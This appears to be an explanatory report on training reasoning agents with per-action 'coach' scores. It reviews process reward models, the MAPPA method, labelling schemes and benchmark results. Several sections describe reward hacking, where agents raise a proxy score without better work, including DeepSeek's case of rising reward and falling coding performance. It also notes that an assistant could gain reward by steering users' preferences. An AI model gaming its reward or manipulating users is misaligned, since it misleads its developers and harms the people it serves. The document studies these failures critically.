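# Training reasoning agents with a coach that scores each action, and how it can reward the wrong behaviour

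## What it means to score an agent's actions during training

A reasoning agent is a language model that works on a task through a series of actions, such as writing a line of a solution, running code and reading the output, or searching for a document. Each action depends on everything that came before. Developers often improve these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, the training system assigns a numerical reward to what the agent did, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from checking the final result. Another method uses a second model, the coach, to score each action separately, and trains the agent on those scores.

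### Agents, actions and rewards

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model in the terms of reinforcement learning. The model is the *policy*, which takes the problem and the steps so far and produces the next step. Each step is an *action*. For an agent with tools, an action is usually a whole turn, including any tool call. The sequence of all actions and tool results in one attempt is the *trajectory*.

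Take a word problem from their paper. A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? The answer is 12. Suppose an agent writes:

1. 3 × 2 = 6, so he uses 6 masks a day.
2. 6 × 2 = 14, so he uses 14 masks in two days.
3. The answer is 14.

A rule that compares the last line with the known answer gives this attempt a 0. This is an *outcome reward*, a single reward for the final result. It is also a *verifiable reward* because a rule computes it. *Process rewards* are given for individual actions, perhaps 1 for the first line and 0 for the second. The third line is harder to score because it correctly copies a wrong number. Uesato and colleagues count the first major mistake and everything after it as incorrect, whereas *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gives no labels beyond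 the first incorrect step.

A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, puts the difference in symbols. If $p$ is the problem and $\tau$ the whole trajectory, an outcome reward is

$$r = R(p, \tau),$$

and the process reward for step $i$ is

$$r_i = R(p, \tau_{1:i-1}, \tau_i),$$

where $\tau_{1:i-1}$ stands for all the steps before it. No later step appears in the second formula, so a process reward of this form cannot depend on how the attempt turns out.

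Rewards affect the agent through two further quantities. The *return* of an action is the total reward from that action onwards, and its *advantage* is how much better that return was than some reference level. The sign of the advantage matters most, because training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, gives a simple way to calculate advantages from outcome rewards. The agent makes 16 attempts at the same question, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts arrive at 12 masks, the average reward is 0.25, so those four get a positive advantage and the other twelve a negative one.

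Every action in an attempt then shares that attempt's advantage. The first line above is correct, but its probability falls along with that of the mistake in the second line because both were part of a losing attempt. Training on outcomes can still work because correct first lines appear more often in winning attempts than in losing ones, but this difference takes many attempts to add up.

### Why researchers want a reward for each action

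An outcome reward is sparse. In DeepSeek's training, a single attempt could run to 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and later to twice that, but the check on the answer yielded only one number. If all 16 attempts at a hard question fail, every reward equals the average, so no attempt has an advantage over any other and the group provides no correctness signal. The waste is greater for agents that use tools. Li, Ren and Yan (2026) note in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* that one run of a multi-agent system can take minutes or hours and still produce only one outcome reward.

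The other complaint is about *credit assignment*, which means deciding how much each action contributed to the result. Lightman and colleagues observe that on hard problems most of a model's solutions contain an error somewhere, so marking another one wrong provides little information. Step-level labels also show where the first mistake occurred and how many steps before it were right.

Outcome rewards can also reinforce bad steps when the final answer is correct. Uesato and colleagues give an example, chosen for how bad it is, in which the model correctly works out 6 masks a day, then writes that the man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2, and answers 12. A rule that checks only the final answer gives this full marks, so training would reinforce the nonsensical statements along with the arithmetic.

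Process rewards could also extend training to tasks without an answer key. Liu and colleagues point out that a rule-based checker needs a reference answer or a specification, and that much useful work has neither.

Uesato and colleagues also make a safety argument, which they did not test. An assistant rewarded for total user satisfaction could gain by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people rate each action on its own, an earlier action gets no credit for a later shift in users' preferences. But this protection holds only if an action's return is its own score alone. Li and colleagues add up the scores from each action onwards, so the later effects count again.

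Scoring each action requires a way to judge whether an action is good. This is mostly easy in arithmetic, but when an agent explores a file system, opening the wrong file may have been a sensible thing to try. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that, for agents in general, the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut, and developers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. A process reward can therefore measure either whether a step is correct or whether it makes success more likely, and these can differ. For example, writing "2 + 2 = 4" in the middle of the mask problem is correct but doesn't help the agent solve it.

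### Coaches and judges

A coach is any model whose scores for single actions serve as training rewards. Developers build coaches in two ways. A *prompted coach* is a general language model that has instructions on how to score but no training for the job. A *learned coach*, which the literature calls a process reward model (PRM), has been trained on labelled steps to score new ones. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) draws much the same distinction between PRMs and "critic models", but it also mentions a dataset for training critics, and this report counts a critic trained that way as a learned coach. When something goes wrong, the developer of a prompted coach can rewrite the instructions in an afternoon, while the developer of a learned coach needs new labels and another round of training.

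Li and colleagues use the word "coach" to distinguish their method from the more familiar "LLM-as-a-judge", which grades a finished answer against a fixed rubric. Their coach evaluates each intermediate action in context, including what the agent could see at the time and what its tools returned.

Researchers have studied some biases, such as whether length or a confident tone raises a grade, much more in judges than in coaches. The same general model can do both jobs, so a bias in a judge is a good reason to look for that bias in a coach, but the coach may not have it. A coach scores a fragment of an attempt along with its tool output, while a judge grades a complete, polished response. A coach also gives many scores per attempt, which are combined into returns before they affect the agent's training.

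### The gap between the score and the work

What the designer wants from the agent is correct and useful work. What training raises is the coach's score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the first as a true reward $r^{*}(x,y)$, which nobody observes directly, and the second as a proxy reward $\tilde{r}(x,y)$, where $x$ is the situation and $y$ what the model produced. The difference is the proxy gap:

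$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y).$$

A gap between the proxy score and a step's true quality does harm when it ranks steps in the wrong order, which is what Wang and colleagues mean by a misspecified reward. If a coach scores two candidate next steps two points too high each, the better step still ranks first. But suppose a terse, correct step gets a 6, and a wrong step that opens with "Let me verify this carefully" gets an 8. The phrase is a *surface feature*, a property of the text that can change without affecting whether the reasoning is correct. Training on these scores makes both the wrong step and the phrase more likely.

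*Reward hacking* is raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. Wang and colleagues also cite a stricter definition, by Skalse and others, under which the true reward must fall. *DeepSeek-R1* documents a case that appears to meet the stricter definition. When DeepSeek trained against a model that scored responses for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. That model scored only the final summary the agent wrote after its reasoning, so it was closer to a judge than to a coach. An agent can hack its reward without knowing that a scorer exists or intending anything, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever scored well.

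A coach's accuracy on a test at the start of training may not hold later, because the agent's output keeps changing. Wang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, high scores tend to go with good work. Further optimisation pushes the agent towards kinds of output that were rare in the coach's training data, and the scores for that output can depend mostly on surface features.

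Verifiable rewards are also proxies. A rule that only compares the final answer with the correct one ignores the rest of the solution, but the solution's tone can't affect the score. A coach covers more of what the designer cares about and is easier to fool. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* says that process reward models (PRMs) bring back, at the level of steps, the "gameability and opacity" that verifiable rewards had removed from outcomes. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on PRM scores can exploit systematic flaws in the PRM.

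### A short history, 2022 to 2025

The early comparisons of process and outcome feedback used models that are now several generations old, so the pattern in their results matters more than the exact numbers. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. A version trained only on final answers had nearly the same error rate as one trained to imitate human-written solutions, with 23.5% and 22.3% of answers wrong. The reasoning differed more. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 19.8% of the first version's contained at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's, though the human raters disagreed enough that both figures have wide uncertainty ranges.

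They then added reinforcement learning against reward models to the imitation training. A reward model trained on step labels did no better than one trained only on whether final answers were right. Wrong steps appeared in 3.8% and 3.4% of correctly answered problems, respectively. They argue that the outcome-trained model had in effect learned to check steps, since its predictions matched the step labels more often (85%) than the outcome labels it was trained on (77%). They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom produces the right answer.

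Six months later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI argued for step labels with evidence from a larger experiment. They collected about 800,000 human labels, trained a PRM on them, and used it to choose the best of many candidate solutions to each problem. The chosen solutions were correct on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a harder benchmark. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, the PRM's choices were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes. They deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the model that wrote the solutions never trained against the PRM's scores. The result therefore shows that step scores can pick out good solutions from a fixed model, but not what happens when the model adapts to those scores.

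By contrast, *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, lists process reward models (PRMs), which score intermediate steps, among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek instead trained its R1-Zero model with rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper format, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The paper gives three reasons for its lack of success with PRMs. It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labelling may not be good enough and manual labelling does not scale. Finally, a model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes resources and complicates training. The paper adds that these failures do not show that PRMs cannot produce good reasoning models.

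One company's experience is weak support for the word "inevitably". The survey by Liu and colleagues supports a milder version of the same view. It finds that PRMs often beat outcome reward models at choosing among solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes win and reward hacking can be severe.

Prompted coaches for tool-using agents avoid some of the problems DeepSeek lists. Each turn with a tool call already serves as a step, and a prompted coach needs no step labels. But it is still just as hard to tell whether the coach's scores are right, and whether an agent can learn to raise them without doing better work.

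## How a prompted coach scores actions

Li and colleagues call their method MAPPA, short for multiagent systems with per-action process rewards from AI feedback. Their paper, published in January 2026, includes the coach's prompts and four of its evaluations in the appendix, so readers can trace a score from the text the coach reads to the number used in training.

In MAPPA, several agents work on a task in a fixed order. They start as copies of one small language model, but each has its own weights, so training one doesn't overwrite what another has learned. The coach is a general-purpose model from Google's Gemini family, and its weights never change.

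### What the coach reads

The coach scores each action from a prompt containing the task and the agent's role, input and response. If the agent ran code, the prompt also includes the code's output and any error messages. The coach gets the true answer only for the last action of the last agent. In data science tasks, it gets accuracy measures instead.

The mathematics prompt doesn't include what later agents did, so the coach's score for a draft solution can't depend on whether the final answer was correct.

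The coach also has no memory between calls. *Agent-as-a-Coach*, which proposes a coach with memory, describes the usual coach as making thousands of evaluations over a training run with no record of its earlier scores.

Actions in MAPPA are large. In the mathematics experiment, one agent writes a draft solution of up to 4,000 tokens, including its private reasoning, and the coach gives all of it a single score. The coach can rank one draft above another, but it can't reward one line of a draft and penalise the next.

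### From the prompt to a number

The short mathematics prompt describes the three agents and their order. It marks one consideration as important: whether the agent performed well given its role and the information it had. The coach should also consider whether the output stayed within the length limit, then judge how much the output helps the whole system succeed. For particular agents, the prompt adds a few questions, such as whether the code is syntactically correct.

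The coach must give a score from 0 ("terrible") to 10 ("perfect"). The mathematics prompt does not define a 4 or a 7. For the last agent, the coach also marks the final answer as correct or incorrect, but the paper's reward formula has no separate term for that mark.

The coach's score out of ten is converted to a scale from 0 to 1 for training, so a 7 becomes 0.7. Li and colleagues found that asking for a score out of ten worked better than asking for a decimal between 0 and 1, though they give no figures. They suspect that ratings out of ten are common in the text that language models learn from, so a 7 carries more meaning for the model than 0.305. The scores in the appendix must already be converted, because scores such as 0.8 appear beside warm praise.

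In those evaluations, the coach writes the score before the critique, so the critique can't have influenced the score unless the model reasoned privately beforehand. The agent never reads the critique. Li and colleagues call the critiques "actionable feedback", but they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that training uses only the score. An agent that gets 0.6 for a misplaced line of code therefore receives the same signal as one that gets 0.6 for a false assumption about geometry.

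### Blaming the right agent

Credit assignment is hardest when one agent's mistake first shows up in another agent's work. This can happen in Li and colleagues' data science pipeline because later agents use files saved by earlier ones. The pipeline works on DSBench, a set of 72 machine-learning tasks in the style of the contest site Kaggle. A Data Engineer cleans and saves the data, a Modeler trains a model on it and saves the model, and an Analyst loads the model and the cleaned test data to produce predictions.

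Suppose the Data Engineer doesn't save `X_test.pkl`, the file with the cleaned test data. Its code runs without an error, and so does the Modeler's. The Analyst's code then crashes because the file doesn't exist. An outcome reward of 0 would penalise all three agents, including the Modeler, which did its job.

Under the data science prompt, if the pipeline produced no predictions, the coach must check the list of files that earlier agents saved. A missing `X_test.pkl` is the Data Engineer's fault, and a missing `model.pkl` is the Modeler's. If both files exist, the Analyst's code is at fault. The project's blog post, *How to finetune any multiagent system on any task*, gives an example in which the Data Engineer gets 3 out of 10, the Modeler 8 and the Analyst 6.

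As the blog post points out, the coach can do this without working out what would have happened if the Data Engineer had acted differently. It only has to compare what each agent saved with what the researchers required it to save. The method therefore takes little computation and is fairly dependable for missing files, but it helps less when a file exists but its contents are wrong. If the Data Engineer saves `X_test.pkl` without a column that the Analyst needs, the Analyst's code may fail with a `KeyError`, which under the prompt's rules is probably the Analyst's own bug.

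The prompt also contradicts itself. Its scoring guide assigns 2 or 3 to code that crashed because of an upstream failure, and 4 or 5 to code with the agent's own errors. An Analyst that did nothing wrong would therefore score lower than one that made mistakes, and lower than the 6 in the blog post. Li and colleagues don't report how the coach handled this conflict during training, or how often it blamed the right agent.

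In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models assign blame without such a checklist. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had the agent and step at fault annotated in each log. The best of their three methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

Newer models do better on the same benchmark. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 each named the right step in 50.8% of the short transcripts, which average 9 steps. On transcripts averaging 29 steps, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25.0% and Opus 5 scored 35.7%. The figures for the longer transcripts are rough because they seem to come from only 28 transcripts, judging by the 3.6-point increments between scores.

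These percentages suggest that the missing-file example works largely because Li and colleagues wrote the dependencies into the prompt. They aren't error rates for MAPPA's coach, though. Finding the one step out of 29 that caused a failure is harder than checking whether three agents saved their files, and a coach that scores every action doesn't have to pick a single cause.

Which step gets the blame is also partly a matter of convention. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) place the failure at the point where the system could no longer recover. If one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent fails to catch it, they blame the checker. Even with this definition, their expert annotators did not always agree at first on which step was decisive (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

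### Two evaluations from training

In one evaluation in MAPPA's appendix, a Data Engineer prepared health records for a model that predicts strokes. Its code listed the columns to process, then created two new columns, including one that combined body-mass index with age. It passed everything to a tool that keeps only the listed columns. The tool dropped both new columns without raising an error, so the Modeler would never have received them.

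The coach found this by reading the code and labelled it a "Critical Flaw". It also flagged that the agent had filled in missing values twice. A check that only tested whether the code ran would have missed both problems.

The score was 0.6, which is generous for a critical flaw. In the scoring guide, a 6 or 7 is for code that ran, saved most of its files and had minor issues. The critique also includes praise for the agent's choice of tools, its treatment of unfamiliar categories and its fixed random seed, and these strengths may have offset the bug in the coach's score. The Data Engineer's average score before training was 5.43 out of 10, so this flawed attempt scored above average. Whether training would reinforce the attempt depends on its return.

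The Analyst in another evaluation did much worse. Its code fitted a new label encoder, a tool that turns categories into numbers, on the test data alone. It should have used the encoders and the model that earlier agents had fitted to the training data. If the training data contain blue, green and red, an encoder that works alphabetically numbers them 0, 1 and 2. If the test data contain only green and red, a new encoder numbers those 0 and 1, so the model would treat every green item as blue and every red item as green.

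The script also used a text-processing tool without fitting it first, and tried to retrain the model on undefined variables. The coach concluded that the code couldn't run and gave it 0.1. Here the score matches the critique. The evidence was also much clearer, because an undefined variable is easier to recognise than a silently dropped column.

Li and colleagues selected these examples. They don't say how many bugs the coach missed, how many it reported that didn't exist, or whether anyone checked a larger sample of its scores.

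### The mathematics experiment

For competition mathematics, Li and colleagues again used three agents. A Problem Solver drafted a solution, a Code Executor could write and run Python to check or compute it, and a Verifier gave the final answer. The system truncated any output longer than 4,000 tokens.

The researchers trained on 512 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, as the coach. They tested on the 30 AIME problems from 2025 and on 32 problems from the AMC, a slightly easier American competition. They ran the experiment with two base models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, which have about 1.5 and 4 billion parameters.

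They also trained Qwen3-4B agents with partial information. The Problem Solver saw the problem, but each later agent saw only the previous agent's output. This lowered the untrained system's accuracy, and training recovered some of the loss.

| System | AMC, untrained | AMC, best | AIME 2025, untrained | AIME 2025, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.9% | 78.1% | 24.2% | 29.2% |
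| Qwen3-4B | 78.1% | 85.9% | 49.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, partial information | 72.7% | 76.6% | 37.5% | 43.3% |

A run of 106 training steps took 8 to 12 hours on eight H100 GPUs, and waiting for the coach was the main bottleneck. Li and colleagues estimate 3,000 to 10,000 coach calls per run, costing $50 to $150.

The published estimate of coach calls looks too low. Each step used 32 problems with two attempts at each, and an attempt needed 3 to 9 calls, so 106 steps would need roughly 20,000 to 61,000 calls. The published range fits a single pass through the 512 problems, which takes 16 steps. The $50 cost estimate fits the larger range better, because if it covered only 3,000 calls, each would cost as much as 220,000 input tokens, far more than the coach needed to read. At either count, a prompted coach costs little compared with collecting hundreds of thousands of human labels.

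### What the gains show

The "best" columns in the table give the highest score that any checkpoint (a saved version of the agents) reached, separately for each test. Li and colleagues evaluated a checkpoint every 4 steps, or about 26 in a run of 106 steps. They acknowledge that picking the best one may bias the results upwards, and that they ran each experiment only once.

The size of this bias depends on how much scores vary by chance. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AIME 2025 ten times and got an average of 22.3% with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. MAPPA's evaluations averaged four attempts at each problem, which would cut the standard deviation to about 2.6 points. The best of 26 such evaluations would be around 5 points above the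 average even if the agents had learned nothing, and the smaller model's whole reported gain on AIME is 5.0 points.

This calculation is only rough, since Hochlehnert and colleagues tested a single model with much longer outputs, but it also casts doubt on the partial-information gains of 3.9 and 5.8 points. Selecting the best of 26 evaluations can't plausibly explain the two largest gains alone, which are 17.5 points on AIME and 17.2 on AMC. Even if each of the 120 attempts (four at each of 30 problems) were an independent coin toss, the best evaluation would beat the average by only about 9 points.

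It is less clear what the agents learned in those runs. The 4,000-token limit is severe for models that reason at length. *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports that a single, untrained Qwen3-4B scores 68.3% on AIME 2025 when its limit allows outputs that average about 22,000 tokens. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, its accuracy falls to 42.6%, and 55.7% of its outputs hit the limit.

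MAPPA's three trained agents, at 66.7%, therefore did about as well as one untrained copy of the same model that was allowed longer outputs. Much of the gain on AIME may come from learning to finish within the output limit. During training, the outputs of all three Qwen3-4B agents became shorter and the Code Executor made successful tool calls more often, and the coach's prompt told it to consider length. Getting the same accuracy from shorter outputs is useful, but it is different from getting better at mathematics. Shorter outputs don't explain every gain, though, since the smaller model's AMC score rose by 17.2 points while its outputs hardly changed in length.

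In each attempt, the coach had the true answer when it scored the Verifier's final action, so the experiment also didn't test coaching without known answers. The coach did score the Problem Solver and the Code Executor without the answer, and Li and colleagues say in their abstract that MAPPA can supervise agents "without ground truth labels".

The most important gap is that Li and colleagues report no run with an outcome reward alone. They compare the trained agents with the same agents before training. They had answers to all 512 problems, so they could have rewarded only correct final answers, much as DeepSeek did to get R1-Zero's large gains on AIME. Without that comparison, we can't credit the improvement to scoring each action.

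For Qwen models, improvement over an untrained baseline is especially weak evidence that a reward works. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

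Researchers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes much of the apparent gain to test problems that Qwen had already seen and to the model adapting to the prompt's format. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes that even coin-toss rewards can make a useful behaviour more accessible if the model already has it.

The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, so they are a poor explanation for MAPPA's result there. They are still a reason to include a control run with random scores, particularly when agents have to adjust to new roles and a tight length limit, because almost any training might help them adjust.

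### How weak a coach could be

Li and colleagues expect that weaker models could also serve as coaches, because the coach has information the agent lacked when it acted, such as the error message its code produced, and because criticising an action afterwards is easier than proposing a good one under uncertainty. They think a weaker coach would still push the agent in the right direction, but with more noise.

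The coach's information advantage varies widely between agents. It is large for the Code Executor, whose results the coach can read, and larger for the Verifier, because the coach has the answer. The coach has no such advantage over the Problem Solver, because that agent uses no tools and the coach scores it without the answer. The coach therefore has to rely on being better at mathematics or on criticism being easier than solving the problem.

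Extra information helps with assigning blame. When Chen and colleagues added the agents' inputs and details of the system to the logs, one method's accuracy at naming the decisive step rose from 17% to 30%. Providing the task's correct answer raised that method's accuracy from 26.1% to 30.3%. Even with this information, it named the wrong step more than two-thirds of the time.

Whether criticism is easier depends on the task. Anyone can check a solution to an equation by substituting it, even if finding it took an hour. But finding the one false step in a long argument may require working through all of it again. For the Data Engineer's dropped columns, the coach had to know how a particular software tool treats unlisted columns, which is much the same knowledge the agent needed to avoid the mistake.

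Zheng and colleagues' results also suggest that weaker models are not merely noisier. On the short transcripts, Qwen 7B named the right step between 11% and 14% of the time, depending on the prompt, while random guessing among 9 steps would give about 11%. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations found the right step 47.6% of the time, so the model seems to encode more about the failure than it puts in its answer. A small model might therefore make a better coach than its written answers suggest, but training the classifier requires labelled failures, and avoiding labels is one of the main attractions of a prompted coach.

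Random errors in a coach's scores also matter less than consistent ones, because scores that are sometimes too low and sometimes too high tend to cancel out over many attempts. If the coach always scores a certain kind of action too high, more attempts only reinforce the mistake. Li and colleagues found such a preference in their own data science coach.

The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the coach for mathematics and a stronger Gemini model for data science (2.5 Pro in the main text, 3 Pro in the appendix). They did not compare different coaches on the same task, so they don't show how weak a coach can be and still work.

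## How a learned coach is trained and how accurate coach scores are

Unlike a prompted coach, a learned coach picks up whatever its training labels measure, including their mistakes.

### Where the labels come from

The most direct way to label a step is to have a person read it. Lightman and colleagues used about 800,000 human labels from a dataset called PRM800K. The researchers started with 1,085,590 labels and removed quality-control items and steps that a labeller couldn't complete. The remaining labels cover 75,000 solutions. To pass a screening test, labellers had to match the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of the steps.

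Labellers also need a rule for scoring the steps that come after a mistake. *AutoPRM* (2024) follows Uesato and colleagues in marking everything from the first significant error onwards as incorrect. Under the rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025), a later step can count as good because it corrects an earlier mistake, and a step that is true but redundant gets an "OK".

*Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Hu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a seven-step solution where the choice of rule matters. The first three steps are correct but repetitive, and the fourth is wrong. The model then recovers with two correct steps but gets the last one wrong. Hu and colleagues count the fifth and sixth steps as correct, but the rule in *AutoPRM* would mark both as incorrect.

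Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced them with computed ones, using a method called Monte Carlo estimation. To label a step, a language model continues the solution from that step several times, and a rule-based check counts how many continuations reach the known answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, used eight continuations per step. If $k$ of the eight succeed, the *soft label* is $k/8$. The *hard label* is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 if none does. Nobody has to read the steps, but labelling a ten-step solution this way takes 80 continuations.

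A developer can also ask a strong language model whether each step is correct, so that a prompted coach in effect produces the training data for a learned one. *SCAN* (2025) describes this as distilling a large model's ability to detect errors into a smaller model. The smaller model will also learn to miss the errors that the large model tends to miss.

For proofs, a program can do the checking. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each written step with a line in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify, and labels the step according to whether Lean accepts the line. The check is strict, but translating a step into Lean can introduce errors. In one of the paper's examples, the mathematics is sound, but the Lean line names a theorem in a form that Lean's library doesn't accept, so the method wrongly records the theorem as misapplied.

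### From labels to scores

The coach starts out as an ordinary language model. Zhang and colleagues replaced the part that predicts the next token with two small layers that output a single number, which they read at the last token of each step. With hard labels, training usually minimises the binary cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\right],$$

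where $y_i$ is the label of step $i$ and $r_i$ is the coach's score, between 0 and 1. If the label is 1 and the coach outputs 0.9, the step adds 0.105 to the loss. If the coach outputs 0.1, it adds 2.303. Confident disagreement with a label is therefore costly, even when the coach is right and the label is wrong.

For soft labels, Zhang and colleagues used the squared difference between score and label as the loss. Other coaches use a ranking loss, which compares the steps' scores with one another. Hu and colleagues tested all three kinds of loss and found that the size of the steps also matters. Adding training examples that merged neighbouring steps into pairs raised average accuracy at choosing among solutions by 0.5 to 3.4 points.

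Some learned coaches write an analysis before they give a score. According to Liu and colleagues, these coaches are often better at choosing among solutions than coaches built on the same base model that output only a number, but they take longer to produce each score. The extra time matters in training, where a coach may have to score tens of thousands of actions.

### How a wrong step gets a good label

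Suppose a solution to the earlier problem, about the man who uses 12 face masks in two days, starts with "3 × 2 = 5, so he uses 5 masks a day". A language model continues from there eight times. In five continuations, it uses the 5 and answers 10. In the other three, it redoes the multiplication, gets 6 masks a day and answers 12.

| Way of labelling | Label for "3 × 2 = 5" |
|---|---|
| Human reader | 0 |
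| Soft label from continuations | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| Hard label from continuations | 1 |

The step counts as correct under the hard label because the model sometimes recovered from it. If the coach already gave this kind of step a score of 0.1, the loss would be 2.303 and training would push the score up. With the human label, the loss would be only 0.105.

Correct steps can be mislabelled too. If a step is right but the problem is so hard that the model finishes it correctly only 10% of the time, the chance that all eight continuations fail is $0.9^8$, or about 43%, and the step then gets a hard label of 0. A better model would mislabel fewer correct steps, but it would also recover from more wrong steps, which would then be labelled correct.

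Requiring more than one success would catch some of the lucky recoveries, but it would also reject many more correct steps. In the same hard problem, a correct step has a 57% chance of at least one success but only a 19% chance of at least two. This may be why Zhang and colleagues got their best coaches from the most lenient rule. They tried every threshold from 1/8 to 7/8, and performance fell as the threshold rose.

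### Comparing the kinds of label

Zhang and colleagues compared the labelling methods by training coaches of the same size on each and testing them on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with trusted labels. For each solution, the coach has to find the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of flawed solutions in which it locates the first error and the percentage of correct solutions it passes, so a coach that passes everything gets 0.

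They also used each coach to choose the best of eight solutions to a problem and checked how often the chosen answer was right.

| Labels used in training | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (Zhang and colleagues' data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model's verdicts | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
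| Human labels (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The coach trained on human labels was best at finding errors and used the least data. The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison, because both methods labelled the same 860,000 solutions. Training on a language model's verdicts scored 6.4 points higher than training on continuations. The human labels covered different solutions, so some of their lead may come from the solutions rather than the labels.

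Coaches trained on continuation labels do poorly mostly on hard problems. On grade-school problems, the coach trained on Zhang and colleagues' continuation labels had a higher F1 than the one trained on human labels, 74.0 against 68.2. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the same continuation-trained coach located only 12.1% of the errors and rejected almost half of the correct solutions. That fits the arithmetic above, in which correct steps in hard problems often get a 0. The coach trained on Math-Shepherd's own data accepted 95% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4% of the errors.

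Checking whether two labelling methods agree is an easy way to remove bad labels. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the continuations and the language model's verdicts placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the solutions remained, and a coach trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all 860,000 verdicts. When they filtered a larger set this way, coaches trained on hard labels did clearly better than those trained on soft labels. The difference had been small before filtering, which they attribute to noise.

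*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses continuations to automatically label the reasoning steps behind software tests. The researchers checked 450 of these labels by hand and corrected 46, or about 10%. The true error rate could be higher, because a reviewer who can see the existing label may be inclined to accept it.

*PRO-Step* (2026) trains a coach for agents that answer questions by searching, using labels from the language model QwQ-32B. The research team labelled 50 trajectories themselves and agreed with 84% of the model's step labels. A further comparison, apparently with labels from a frontier model, measured agreement with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps. The instructions were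 to judge whether a reasoning step provided "new useful information", and two careful readers can easily disagree about that. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that comparison, but a coach for long reasoning would have to score many more of them.

Some disagreements come from differences in labelling rules, so more careful labelling wouldn't remove them. *LeanPRM* labels the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench ignores a missing justification unless it affects the validity of the solution. A coach trained on the stricter rule will flag some solutions too early by ProcessBench's standard. Early flags rose from 158 to 236 to 379 over three checkpoints of the LeanPRM model, though its training data also changed between the first two. *LeanPRM* suggests that the stricter rule may explain most of the model's shortfall on ProcessBench but doesn't test this.

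### Correct, or likely to succeed

The mask example also shows that human labels and continuations measure different things. A human labeller answers the question "is this step correct?" Continuations estimate how likely the attempt is to succeed from here, which can be written as

$$V^{\pi}(\tau_{1:i}) = \Pr(\text{correct final answer} \mid p, \tau_{1:i}, \pi),$$

where $p$ is the problem, $\tau_{1:i}$ are the steps so far and $\pi$ is the model that finishes the solution. In reinforcement learning, a model that estimates this is a *value model*. Zhang and colleagues argue that continuation labels turn a PRM into a value model, and that this is a basic reason why such PRMs are poor at finding errors.

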